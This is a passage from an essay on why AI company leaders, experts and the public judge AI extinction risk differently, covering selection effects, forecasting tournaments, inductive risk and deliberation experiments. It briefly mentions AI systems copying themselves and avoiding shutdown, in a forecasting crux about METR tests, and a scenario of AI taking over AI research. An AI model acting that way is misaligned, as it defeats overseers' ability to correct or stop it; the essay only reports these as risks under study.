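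### Hiring, promotion and information

A company can take risks that its employees would reject as individuals. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* points out that a company interested only in money has no reason to consider the end of the world worse than bankruptcy. In the essay's example, such a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market. If its value is proportional to its market share, the gamble leaves it with 90% of its value in expectation and the cautious choice leaves it with 80%, so it would gamble even if almost all its employees would rather lose the customers.

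A company can get employees to cooperate by hiring people who underestimate the danger. Suppose the true risk is 10% and applicants' estimates follow a bell curve around it, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the company hired only people who estimated the risk at below 7%, it could recruit about 16% of applicants, and its staff would give an average estimate of about 5.4%. The employees could all be honest and careful, and when they asked one another for a second opinion, their colleagues would agree with them.

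This can happen without any manager planning it. The OpenAI employee who commented on the essay wrote that many people worried about extinction refuse to join the company, and that worried staff often leave because of stress. Dismissals seemed to be a much smaller factor. The employee knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries, and described that case as complicated.

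Promotion can influence which risks people study. According to the same employee, OpenAI gives more support to work that is obviously useful to the company. Safety research is therefore more likely to get support if it also improves a model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. A researcher studying a danger that might appear in five years would have a harder time getting it.

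A lab may also miss a danger because the facts needed to recognise it are spread across teams that don't share them. The OpenAI employee agreed that teams in a large company often fail to talk to one another, but doubted that this explained why some people worried about extinction and others did not. These are one person's impressions of one company, and the essay presents its mechanisms as possibilities and does not measure how much any of them matters.

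Another commenter's more sympathetic explanation was that employees may think their work is dangerous but believe a less responsible company would take over if theirs failed. Amodei makes a similar argument for Anthropic. The commenter thought the reasoning could be sensible, but found it worrying that people at so many AI companies believed it about their own employer.

### The group with the lowest estimate builds

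Selection can produce overconfident builders even if nobody has a bad motive. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one of several groups can, on its own, take an action that affects everyone.

Suppose ten groups independently estimate the risk of building a dangerous AI system. The true risk is 10%, and the estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of 3 points. They are unbiased, since they would average 10% over many repetitions. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

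expected lowest estimate = 10% − 1.54 × 3% ≈ 5.4%

If the most optimistic group builds, it will on average estimate the risk at about half its true size. The result is similar if each of the ten groups builds only when it estimates the risk at below 6%. A single group has about a 9% chance of making an estimate that low, but there is about a 62% chance that at least one will.

The effect is smaller when there are fewer groups or when they make the same mistakes. With three independent groups, the lowest estimate averages about 7.5%. AI labs read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably related. If three quarters of the variance in the ten groups' errors were shared, the lowest estimate would average about 7.7%. But when errors are shared, all the groups may underestimate the risk together.

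This example doesn't depend on race, sex or worldview. Ten groups that each perfectly represented the whole population would still produce an overoptimistic builder, so changing who sits on the boards would not correct this part of the problem.

The simple version fits some AI leaders poorly, since Amodei and Musk have publicly given high estimates of the risk. But selection can also favour people who accept more risk or who have great confidence in their own ability to reduce it. Suppose ten possible founders each estimate how much their company would lower the overall risk, when in fact none of the companies would change it. With the same spread of errors, the most confident founder would expect a reduction of about 4.6 points. That person could start a company because they were deeply worried about AI. This example extends the argument by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, and it does not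 show that any actual founder is mistaken.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that groups in this position give weight to one another's judgments before acting alone, for example by voting. In the example with ten independent groups, the average of their estimates would fall below 6% only about once in 80,000 attempts. Competition makes this hard to arrange, because a lab that waits for the others may lose its place to one that doesn't. Giving every group a veto would create the opposite error. Among ten regulators who could each block a system, the most worried would estimate the same 10% risk at about 14.6% on average, and might block systems worth building.

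## Whether seeing less risk is an error

The example of the ten groups assumed a true risk of 10%, so the lowest estimate was too low. Nobody knows the true risk from advanced AI, so a low estimate may be right.

### What a gap between groups proves

Suppose one group thinks pesticides kill 100 Americans a year and another thinks they kill 1,000. At least one group is wrong. If the true number is 100, the less worried group is right, but if it is 5,000, both groups underestimate the danger.

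The probability of a single event is less clear-cut, because it depends on what a person knows. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another studies satellite images and gives 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest. Both can be well calibrated, yet they disagree every day because the second has better information. Two people with different extinction estimates may likewise both be reasoning sensibly, though at least one probably lacks or has misread some evidence.

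Groups may also judge the national risk from different local conditions. Suppose a fifth of a country's people live beside chemical plants and face a yearly risk of death from pollution of 5 in 10,000, while everyone else faces 1 in 10,000. The national average is 1.8 in 10,000. If people know their own risk exactly but assume the whole country is like their street, those beside the plants will overestimate the national risk and everyone else will underestimate it. Something similar may affect the American surveys, since nonwhite respondents more often reported serious pollution where they lived. An official who dismissed their higher ratings as a mistake about the country could miss accurate information about their neighbourhoods.

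### Deaths as a standard for familiar hazards

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how often Americans died from 41 causes. People overestimated deaths from rare, dramatic causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common ones such as stroke and diabetes. They thought accidents and disease killed about the same number of people, but disease killed about 15 times as many.

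Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Lichtenstein then compared 15 risk experts with students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of a business and professional club. *Rating the Risks* (1979) reported that the experts' ratings of 30 activities and technologies had a correlation of .92 with yearly deaths, compared with .50 to .62 for the three lay groups. Students and League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, while the experts ranked it 20th.

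Students and League members saw more risk in nuclear power than the experts did, yet they gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in a typical year of all 30 items. They were worried about a huge accident. Yearly death counts cannot show that this worry is mistaken, because a technology that kills nobody for thirty years may still kill thousands later. The experts may also have matched the death rates so closely because they took "risk" to mean yearly deaths.

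In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The 15 experts in the 1979 study included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, who could hardly have been experts on all 30 items. In later studies, the experts often also differed from the public in sex or education, and either difference could explain the results. The review shows that the experts' superiority is unproven, which does not mean that laypeople are just as accurate.

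Death rates support some of the low risk ratings that white men gave in the 1994 survey, but not others. White men rated the risk of nuclear power lower than other people did, and American nuclear plants had killed very few members of the public. But they also gave lower ratings to cigarette smoking, which was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. If "high health risk" is the right answer for smoking, white men were further from it than white women were. People who tend to rate risks low will be more accurate about hazards that others exaggerate, but less accurate about severe hazards.

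### AI forecasts that have come due

Advanced AI has no death statistics of this kind, but researchers can check forecasts of how fast it would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting near-term events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

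| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

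Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four results more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are not independent, and multiplying their ratios together would overstate the evidence for the experts' view of AI progress at about 65 to 1. The strength of the evidence is probably closer to the ratio for a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1. Four related results are also too few to measure either group's calibration.

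The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would therefore seem to have good judgment about AI but not about hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

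The institute has since set up a panel that regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

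One such surprise does not prove that the panel was badly calibrated, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Some panellists had also given low figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But other forecasts were also too slow. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

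In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thought it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. The comparison was informal, and Todd had publicly argued that AI would advance quickly, though he also reported that many of his own forecasts had been too slow.

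Some of the people most worried about AI made the opposite error and expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than humans within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their forecast was still closer than those of most forecasters who expected little change.

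### Why these scores do not settle extinction estimates

A good record on AI progress gives some reason to trust company leaders about what their next models will be able to do. It gives less reason to trust them about danger, which also depends on what happens once those abilities exist. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems:

probability of disaster = probability that very powerful AI arrives × probability of disaster if it does

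Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that such AI will arrive this century and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The overall estimate of disaster is then 0.5%, and learning that the AI is certain to arrive would raise it only to 1%. If the forecaster is badly wrong about the danger, the error must be mainly in the estimate of disaster if the AI arrives, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

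Experts and superforecasters now largely agree on how likely AGI is to arrive before 2100. The median member of each group gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists. Participants in the 2022 tournament differed much more about extinction. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

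The speed of AI progress still affects the danger. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Panellists explained that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Someone who expected slow progress and then saw rapid progress should therefore become more worried, according to the experts' figures.

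Accurate forecasters in the tournament were no more likely than inaccurate ones to be worried about long-term dangers, as the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. The institute expects to score more of the tournament's questions in 2030, which will show whether accuracy over eight years is more closely related to those estimates.

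*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* scored predictions about international politics made in 1988 and 1997, covering the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. An expert's advantage in one subject is therefore weak evidence of an advantage in another, even within the same field.

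We may never be able to usefully score estimates of extinction risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptical participants gave 0.12%. The sceptics therefore gave a 99.88% chance of no such catastrophe, and the concerned participants gave 80%. If none occurs by 2100, the evidence will favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1, and most of the participants will have died by then. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the estimates.

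AI systems now estimate these risks too. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median estimate from four leading models of 12.3% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, compared with 5% from the panel's experts. For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' forecasting record, like the human one, comes from questions with known answers, so it has the same weakness.

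Which group sees less risk also depends on the question. On the panel, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts. Yet the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the experts gave 62% and the superforecasters 70%. Critics of the industry therefore cannot assume that ordinary people would give higher estimates for every danger.

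### The probability at which building is worth the risk

Even a perfect estimate of the danger would not determine whether to build. Let p be the probability of disaster, B the net gain if all goes well, and L the net loss if disaster comes. Both are measured against not building. Building has a positive expected value when:

(1 − p) × B − p × L > 0

Rearranging gives the threshold below which it makes sense to proceed:

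p < B ÷ (B + L)

Two directors can vote differently without either making an error about the risk. Suppose they agree that B is 1 and p is 2%. One thinks a disaster would be 19 times as bad as success would be good, so her threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, and she votes to build. The other thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so his threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%, and he votes against building.

Directors can also disagree about the danger but vote the same way, as would happen if a third director shared the first one's values but estimated the risk at 4%. At least one of the two estimates would probably be wrong, but the error would not affect the decision.

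The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses count. If the second director gave ten times as much weight to the gains because he owned a large share of the company, his threshold would rise from 1% to 10 ÷ 109, or about 9%, and he would vote to build.

### How values affect what counts as enough evidence

In the threshold calculation, someone estimates the probability first and applies values afterwards. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot separate the two steps. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles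 has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples was a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and reached different tumour counts. Calling borderline slides cancerous would make a false alarm more likely, with unnecessary costs for industry, while calling them healthy would make it more likely that people would be exposed to a poison.

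AI companies face similar choices when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose a novice using the model completes slightly more steps than one without it, but the difference could be due to chance. A team that thinks delaying the model's release would be very harmful may require stronger evidence before it reports a danger than a team that mainly fears an attack. Both teams could describe their data honestly and publish opposite conclusions. An outsider who compared only the conclusions might decide that one team was ignorant or biased, even though the teams had disagreed about which mistake was worse.

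Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% must still accept that the evidence supports that figure, which raises the same problem. Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can avoid controversial value judgments by stating their uncertainty openly, for example by giving a wide range.

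Jeffrey and Betz offer good practical advice for AI. A company that reports a risk of "between 1% and 10%" leaves more of the decision to its readers than one that calls its system "safe". But producing that range still requires someone to decide which tests to run and how to classify borderline results.

Heather Douglas accepts that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but not that they may replace evidence. An executive who demands strong proof of danger because a delay would lead to deaths is making a value judgment that other people can dispute. It would be wishful thinking, and an error, for the executive to lower a risk estimate from 10% to 2% because the technology would be wonderful.

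### When the cause of a belief should lower confidence in it

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction about meaning, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He still found the arguments for the distinction convincing, but he suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. An AI engineer may likewise suspect that she thinks AI is safe only because her colleagues think so.

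A social cause does not by itself discredit a belief. Medical students believe that bacteria cause cholera because their teachers said so, but the teachers would have said something else if the research had come out differently. Learning what caused a belief should lower confidence in it when the same process would probably have produced it whatever the facts were.

Some social positions give people better access to the facts. Philosophers who defend standpoint theory, including Sandra Harding, argue that people with little power can notice harms that the powerful overlook. Sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) describes a well-known case. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists first expected to restrict sheep sales for three weeks, because they assumed the caesium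 would behave as it does in clay soils. But plants kept absorbing it from the hills' acidic peat, and restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012.

The farmers also warned that one experiment would fail because it kept sheep in small fenced plots, whereas the sheep normally roamed the open hills. The scientists later abandoned it. However, the farmers knew about sheep and grazing, and explaining the caesium required soil science. People who live with a hazard can learn a great deal about part of it without learning how large it is overall.

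A job applicant may similarly know that an automated system has misread her employment history, even though its developer does not. She cannot tell from her own case how often it misreads other people's. The argument for listening to exposed people is therefore strong for harms that are already happening. It is much weaker for extinction, because everyone is exposed to that danger and nobody has experienced it.

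The test applies equally to people who are worried about AI and those who are not. Suppose a company's staff call a model safe 98% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous. Their reassurance is only about 1.2 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, so it should barely change anyone's mind. Their warnings are far more informative. The staff call 20% of dangerous models dangerous but only 2% of safe ones, so a warning is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous.

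Suppose a campaign group has the opposite tendency and calls 98% of dangerous models dangerous, but also 80% of safe ones. A listener learns as little from its warnings as from the company's reassurances, but should give its rare reassurances as much weight as the company's warnings. Nobody has measured these rates for real AI companies or campaigners.

There is some evidence of distortion among worried people. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the tournament's strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These proponents also overestimated how worried other participants were about long-range AI risk. Karger and colleagues think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody is likely to prove them wrong. This could affect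 unworried people just as much.

Repetition might influence either side too. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) suggest that people who constantly read predictions of doom may come to think AI is more dangerous than it is, while people who constantly hear companies call their products safe may come to believe it. They also note that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody can remember an example of it. In both cases they are applying general psychological findings, which they did not test on AI developers or safety researchers.

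Discounting a group's judgment does not make the opposite judgment true. If an engineer would have called a model safe whatever the facts were, her opinion is not evidence either way. If she can point to a test that outsiders have repeated, they can rely on the result and give much less weight to who pays her salary.

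## What deliberation designs can correct

Discussion can make a group's judgment of a risk better or worse, depending on who takes part and how they talk. In a company meeting, the chief executive may speak first and name a figure that everyone else stays close to. Junior staff may keep their doubts to themselves, and the group may not know what objections an outsider would raise. Researchers have designed procedures to prevent these failures, some for experts estimating a quantity and others for members of the public working out what they want.

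### Private estimates before and after discussion

Structured elicitation is a way of collecting experts' estimates so that loud or senior people do not dominate. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested one version at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts from fields such as medicine, quarantine and ecology. The experts' experience ranged from none to 50 years.

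The experts first described their training and experience to one another. Each then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else would do on a set of test questions. The average rating a person received from colleagues was a measure of their status.

The experts then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, to which the researchers knew the answers. For each question they gave the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within their range. Asking for the extremes first is meant to make people think about how wrong they could be before they settle on a number.

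A facilitator showed all the ranges on a chart, and the group discussed why they differed. People could clear up what a word meant or question someone's evidence. Everyone then wrote a second answer in private, and nobody had to agree with the group.

The experts had firm and consistent ideas about who would do well. Their self-ratings correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at .68 to .94, even where most of them were strangers who had introduced themselves for about a minute. But status was a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between the two was not statistically significant in any of the six workshops, before or after discussion.

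Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so the tests could have missed a moderate relationship. After discussion, higher-status experts were more accurate in five of the six workshops, though the correlation was close to zero in one of those five. The average correlation across all six, weighted by workshop size, was about .18. Status may therefore help a listener a little in judging who is right, but far less than the experts themselves expected.

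Average accuracy improved substantially after discussion in every workshop. The group's average answer was usually at least about as good as its most highly regarded member's. Discussion may not explain all of the improvement, because the experts also saw one another's estimates, and someone who moves towards the group's average will often become more accurate without learning anything about the subject.

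A later version of the procedure is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test with 76 participants in natural resource management. Their type of employer, title, nationality and age made no clear difference to how well they did before discussion, although those who had published at least one report or paper seemed better calibrated. Neither study shows whether the procedure narrows differences between men and women or between people with different worldviews.

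An AI company could use the procedure before testing a model. Suppose it wants to know how many of 50 novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help. Executives, safety researchers and outside biologists could each write down an estimate privately, discuss their differences and estimate again. The chief executive's guess would not influence the others' first estimates, and the test would later show whose estimates were closest.

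The procedure would help less with extinction estimates. Discussion could reveal that people mean different things by "disempowerment", as some respondents at the February 2026 summit did, but there would be no test results to correct anyone's estimate. Private estimates also can't fix an error that everyone shares, as when a company has hired only people who underestimate a danger.

### Two camps argue about extinction

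In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together and settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. The method is meant for disputes that persist because each side has misunderstood the other or has never said what would persuade it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They found these participants mostly through recommendations and a search for reputable AI safety researchers. They counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as existential catastrophe.

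The participants gave a first estimate and then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp. They had to summarise the other person's view and then look for "cruxes", questions that would usually have an answer by 2030 and that would change their estimates for 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants first spent about ten minutes on each question, then about an hour on each of the best ones. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

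| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, first | Sceptics, final | Concerned, first | Concerned, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

Eight weeks of argument persuaded very few people. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of those six explained the change by saying that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and the group's mean fell slightly while its median rose.

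Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main obstacle, because the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. However, one reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's argument left out that group's opening claim, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Based on the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

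That seems very little for such an alarming event, but there is a mathematical reason for it. A consistent forecaster's present estimate, p, already allows for both possible answers:

p = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

In an example from the report, a concerned participant who starts at 25% gives a certain event a 20% chance. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not:

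0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Someone worried about AI could be greatly reassured by future news, but thinks it more likely that the news will make them slightly more worried. If both camps' estimates already account for what they expect to happen in this way, neither can expect the news to bring it much closer to the other.

The two camps agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave similar chances (30% and 40%) that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, over the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected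 it in 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues link much of the remaining disagreement to worldview. They mean basic assumptions about how events unfold, not the preferences for hierarchy or individualism that Kahan measures. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that humans' arrival had driven many less intelligent species extinct. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use in forecasting.

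Readers of the summary disagreed about what the last difference meant. One thought it came from the positions themselves, since a person who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to convince a group of good forecasters should count heavily against such an argument. This reader also suspected that the concerned group had more to lose, because people working on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right.

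The project was small, and the researchers chose participants for their disagreement, so it cannot show how ordinary AI researchers would respond. But scholars with opposing theories often change their beliefs only a little when they work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory applied.

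People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on what to do. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. A future collaboration might therefore achieve more by looking for precautions that both sides support.

Knowing which kind of disagreement the participants have would also help. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises of the two sides into definitions, facts, causes and moral claims. An adversarial collaboration suits disputes about facts and causes. Experts have no special authority over moral claims, such as how much danger is acceptable in return for medical progress, which is a reason to include non-experts.

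### Like-minded groups in Colorado

A minipublic is a group of citizens chosen by lot to study an issue, hear from experts and give a considered view. It is meant to correct two problems. Decision makers may hold values that other people do not share, and ordinary opinion polls record the views of people who have had no reason to study the question.

The best-known objection to deliberation is that it can make people more extreme. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

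This tendency is called group polarisation. Sunstein attributes it partly to the arguments that members bring to the discussion. Suppose there are ten good arguments for releasing an AI model and ten against. Each of six colleagues knows four of the arguments for release but only one of those against. Together they may hear all ten arguments for release but at most six against. Each person learns something true but comes away with a more lopsided view. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group and move in the direction it seems to favour.

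A meeting of an AI company's leaders is more like the Colorado groups than a minipublic, because colleagues often share an outlook and have heard the same arguments. If they begin less worried about AI than other people, discussion may leave them less worried still. Likewise, discussion among people who joined an organisation because they fear AI may leave them more afraid. Both claims are extrapolations from a small experiment on political opinions.

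### America in One Room

A national experiment in 2019 had the opposite result. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how 526 registered voters, chosen to represent the country, spent a long weekend in Dallas for a Deliberative Poll. This kind of minipublic records each person's opinion before and after discussion and does not ask for a joint decision.

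The voters first answered a survey, then received booklets and short videos with the best arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. Experts with opposing views had checked these materials. The organisers randomly assigned the voters to groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their own opinions. Each group discussed the proposals and agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. At the end, the voters repeated the survey confidentially. A control group of 844 voters answered almost the same surveys but did not attend.

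Before the event, Democrats and Republicans were strongly divided on 26 of the 47 proposals. Their average positions moved closer together on 22 of these, and the change was significant compared with the control group on 20. The table gives some of the averages, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
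|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give each newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The parties sometimes moved closer together because both shifted in the same direction, one further than the other. On refugees, Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position, while Democrats moved further from the Republicans'. On the minimum wage and the bonds, support fell in both parties, but more among Democrats. Since some left-wing proposals lost support, a general left-wing bias in the materials does not easily explain the results.

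Participants also grew warmer toward their opponents. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. People who began with extreme views on many issues warmed the most.

The Colorado groups were politically uniform, while the Dallas groups mixed people at random. The Dallas participants also had balanced briefings, neutral moderators and access to experts from both sides, which exposed them to arguments that a like-minded group would not hear. Fishkin and colleagues think confidential answers also helped, because nobody had to show loyalty to a side. Confidentiality is probably not the main explanation, since Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie found that the Colorado participants' anonymous opinions became more extreme too.

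The two events differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature matters most. Some earlier Deliberative Polls tested these features separately, and people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Giving executives a balanced briefing may therefore change their opinions less than having them discuss it with people who disagree.

The results were weaker on the environment, the subject of much of the research on the white male effect. The parties moved significantly closer on only three of the six divisive environmental proposals, compared with all five on immigration. The gap on oil and gas grew slightly. The survey also measured what policies people wanted, which is closer to risk acceptance than to risk perception, and it compared parties instead of cultural worldviews. It is uncertain how far the same weekend would have narrowed the differences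 Kahan found.

Moving closer together also doesn't make people more accurate. If one party had been right about a danger and the other wrong, a compromise would have made the first party's judgment worse. Unlike Burgman and colleagues, Fishkin and colleagues did not score anyone's beliefs against known facts. They say that some effects faded later, although others lasted more than a year.

### The number of women and the voting rule

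Including someone in a group does not ensure that the others listen to them. The political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker tested this in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012). They formed 94 five-person groups with between zero and five women in each. Each group discussed and chose a principle for distributing income, which then affected what its members earned. Some groups decided by majority vote, and others had to agree unanimously.

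Women generally spoke less than men and had less influence. The inequality disappeared under majority rule when women were a large majority, and under unanimity when there were few women. Unanimity probably helped because the group had to win over a lone woman, whereas a majority could have outvoted her without answering her. It protects whoever is outnumbered, so it can also help the men in a mostly female group.

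Given this finding, adding another woman to a mostly male board that decides by majority may change its discussions less than the difference between men's and women's average perceived risk would imply. A board could require unanimity to approve a dangerous release, but a single member could then block a release that was worth making. Collecting private estimates before the meeting has fewer drawbacks, since every member's estimate counts equally, however little that member speaks.

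Strangers in an experiment may behave differently from directors, who know one another and have legal duties. The groups also discussed income, and men and women may differ in confidence on that subject for reasons that do not apply to AI.

### Does diversity beat ability?

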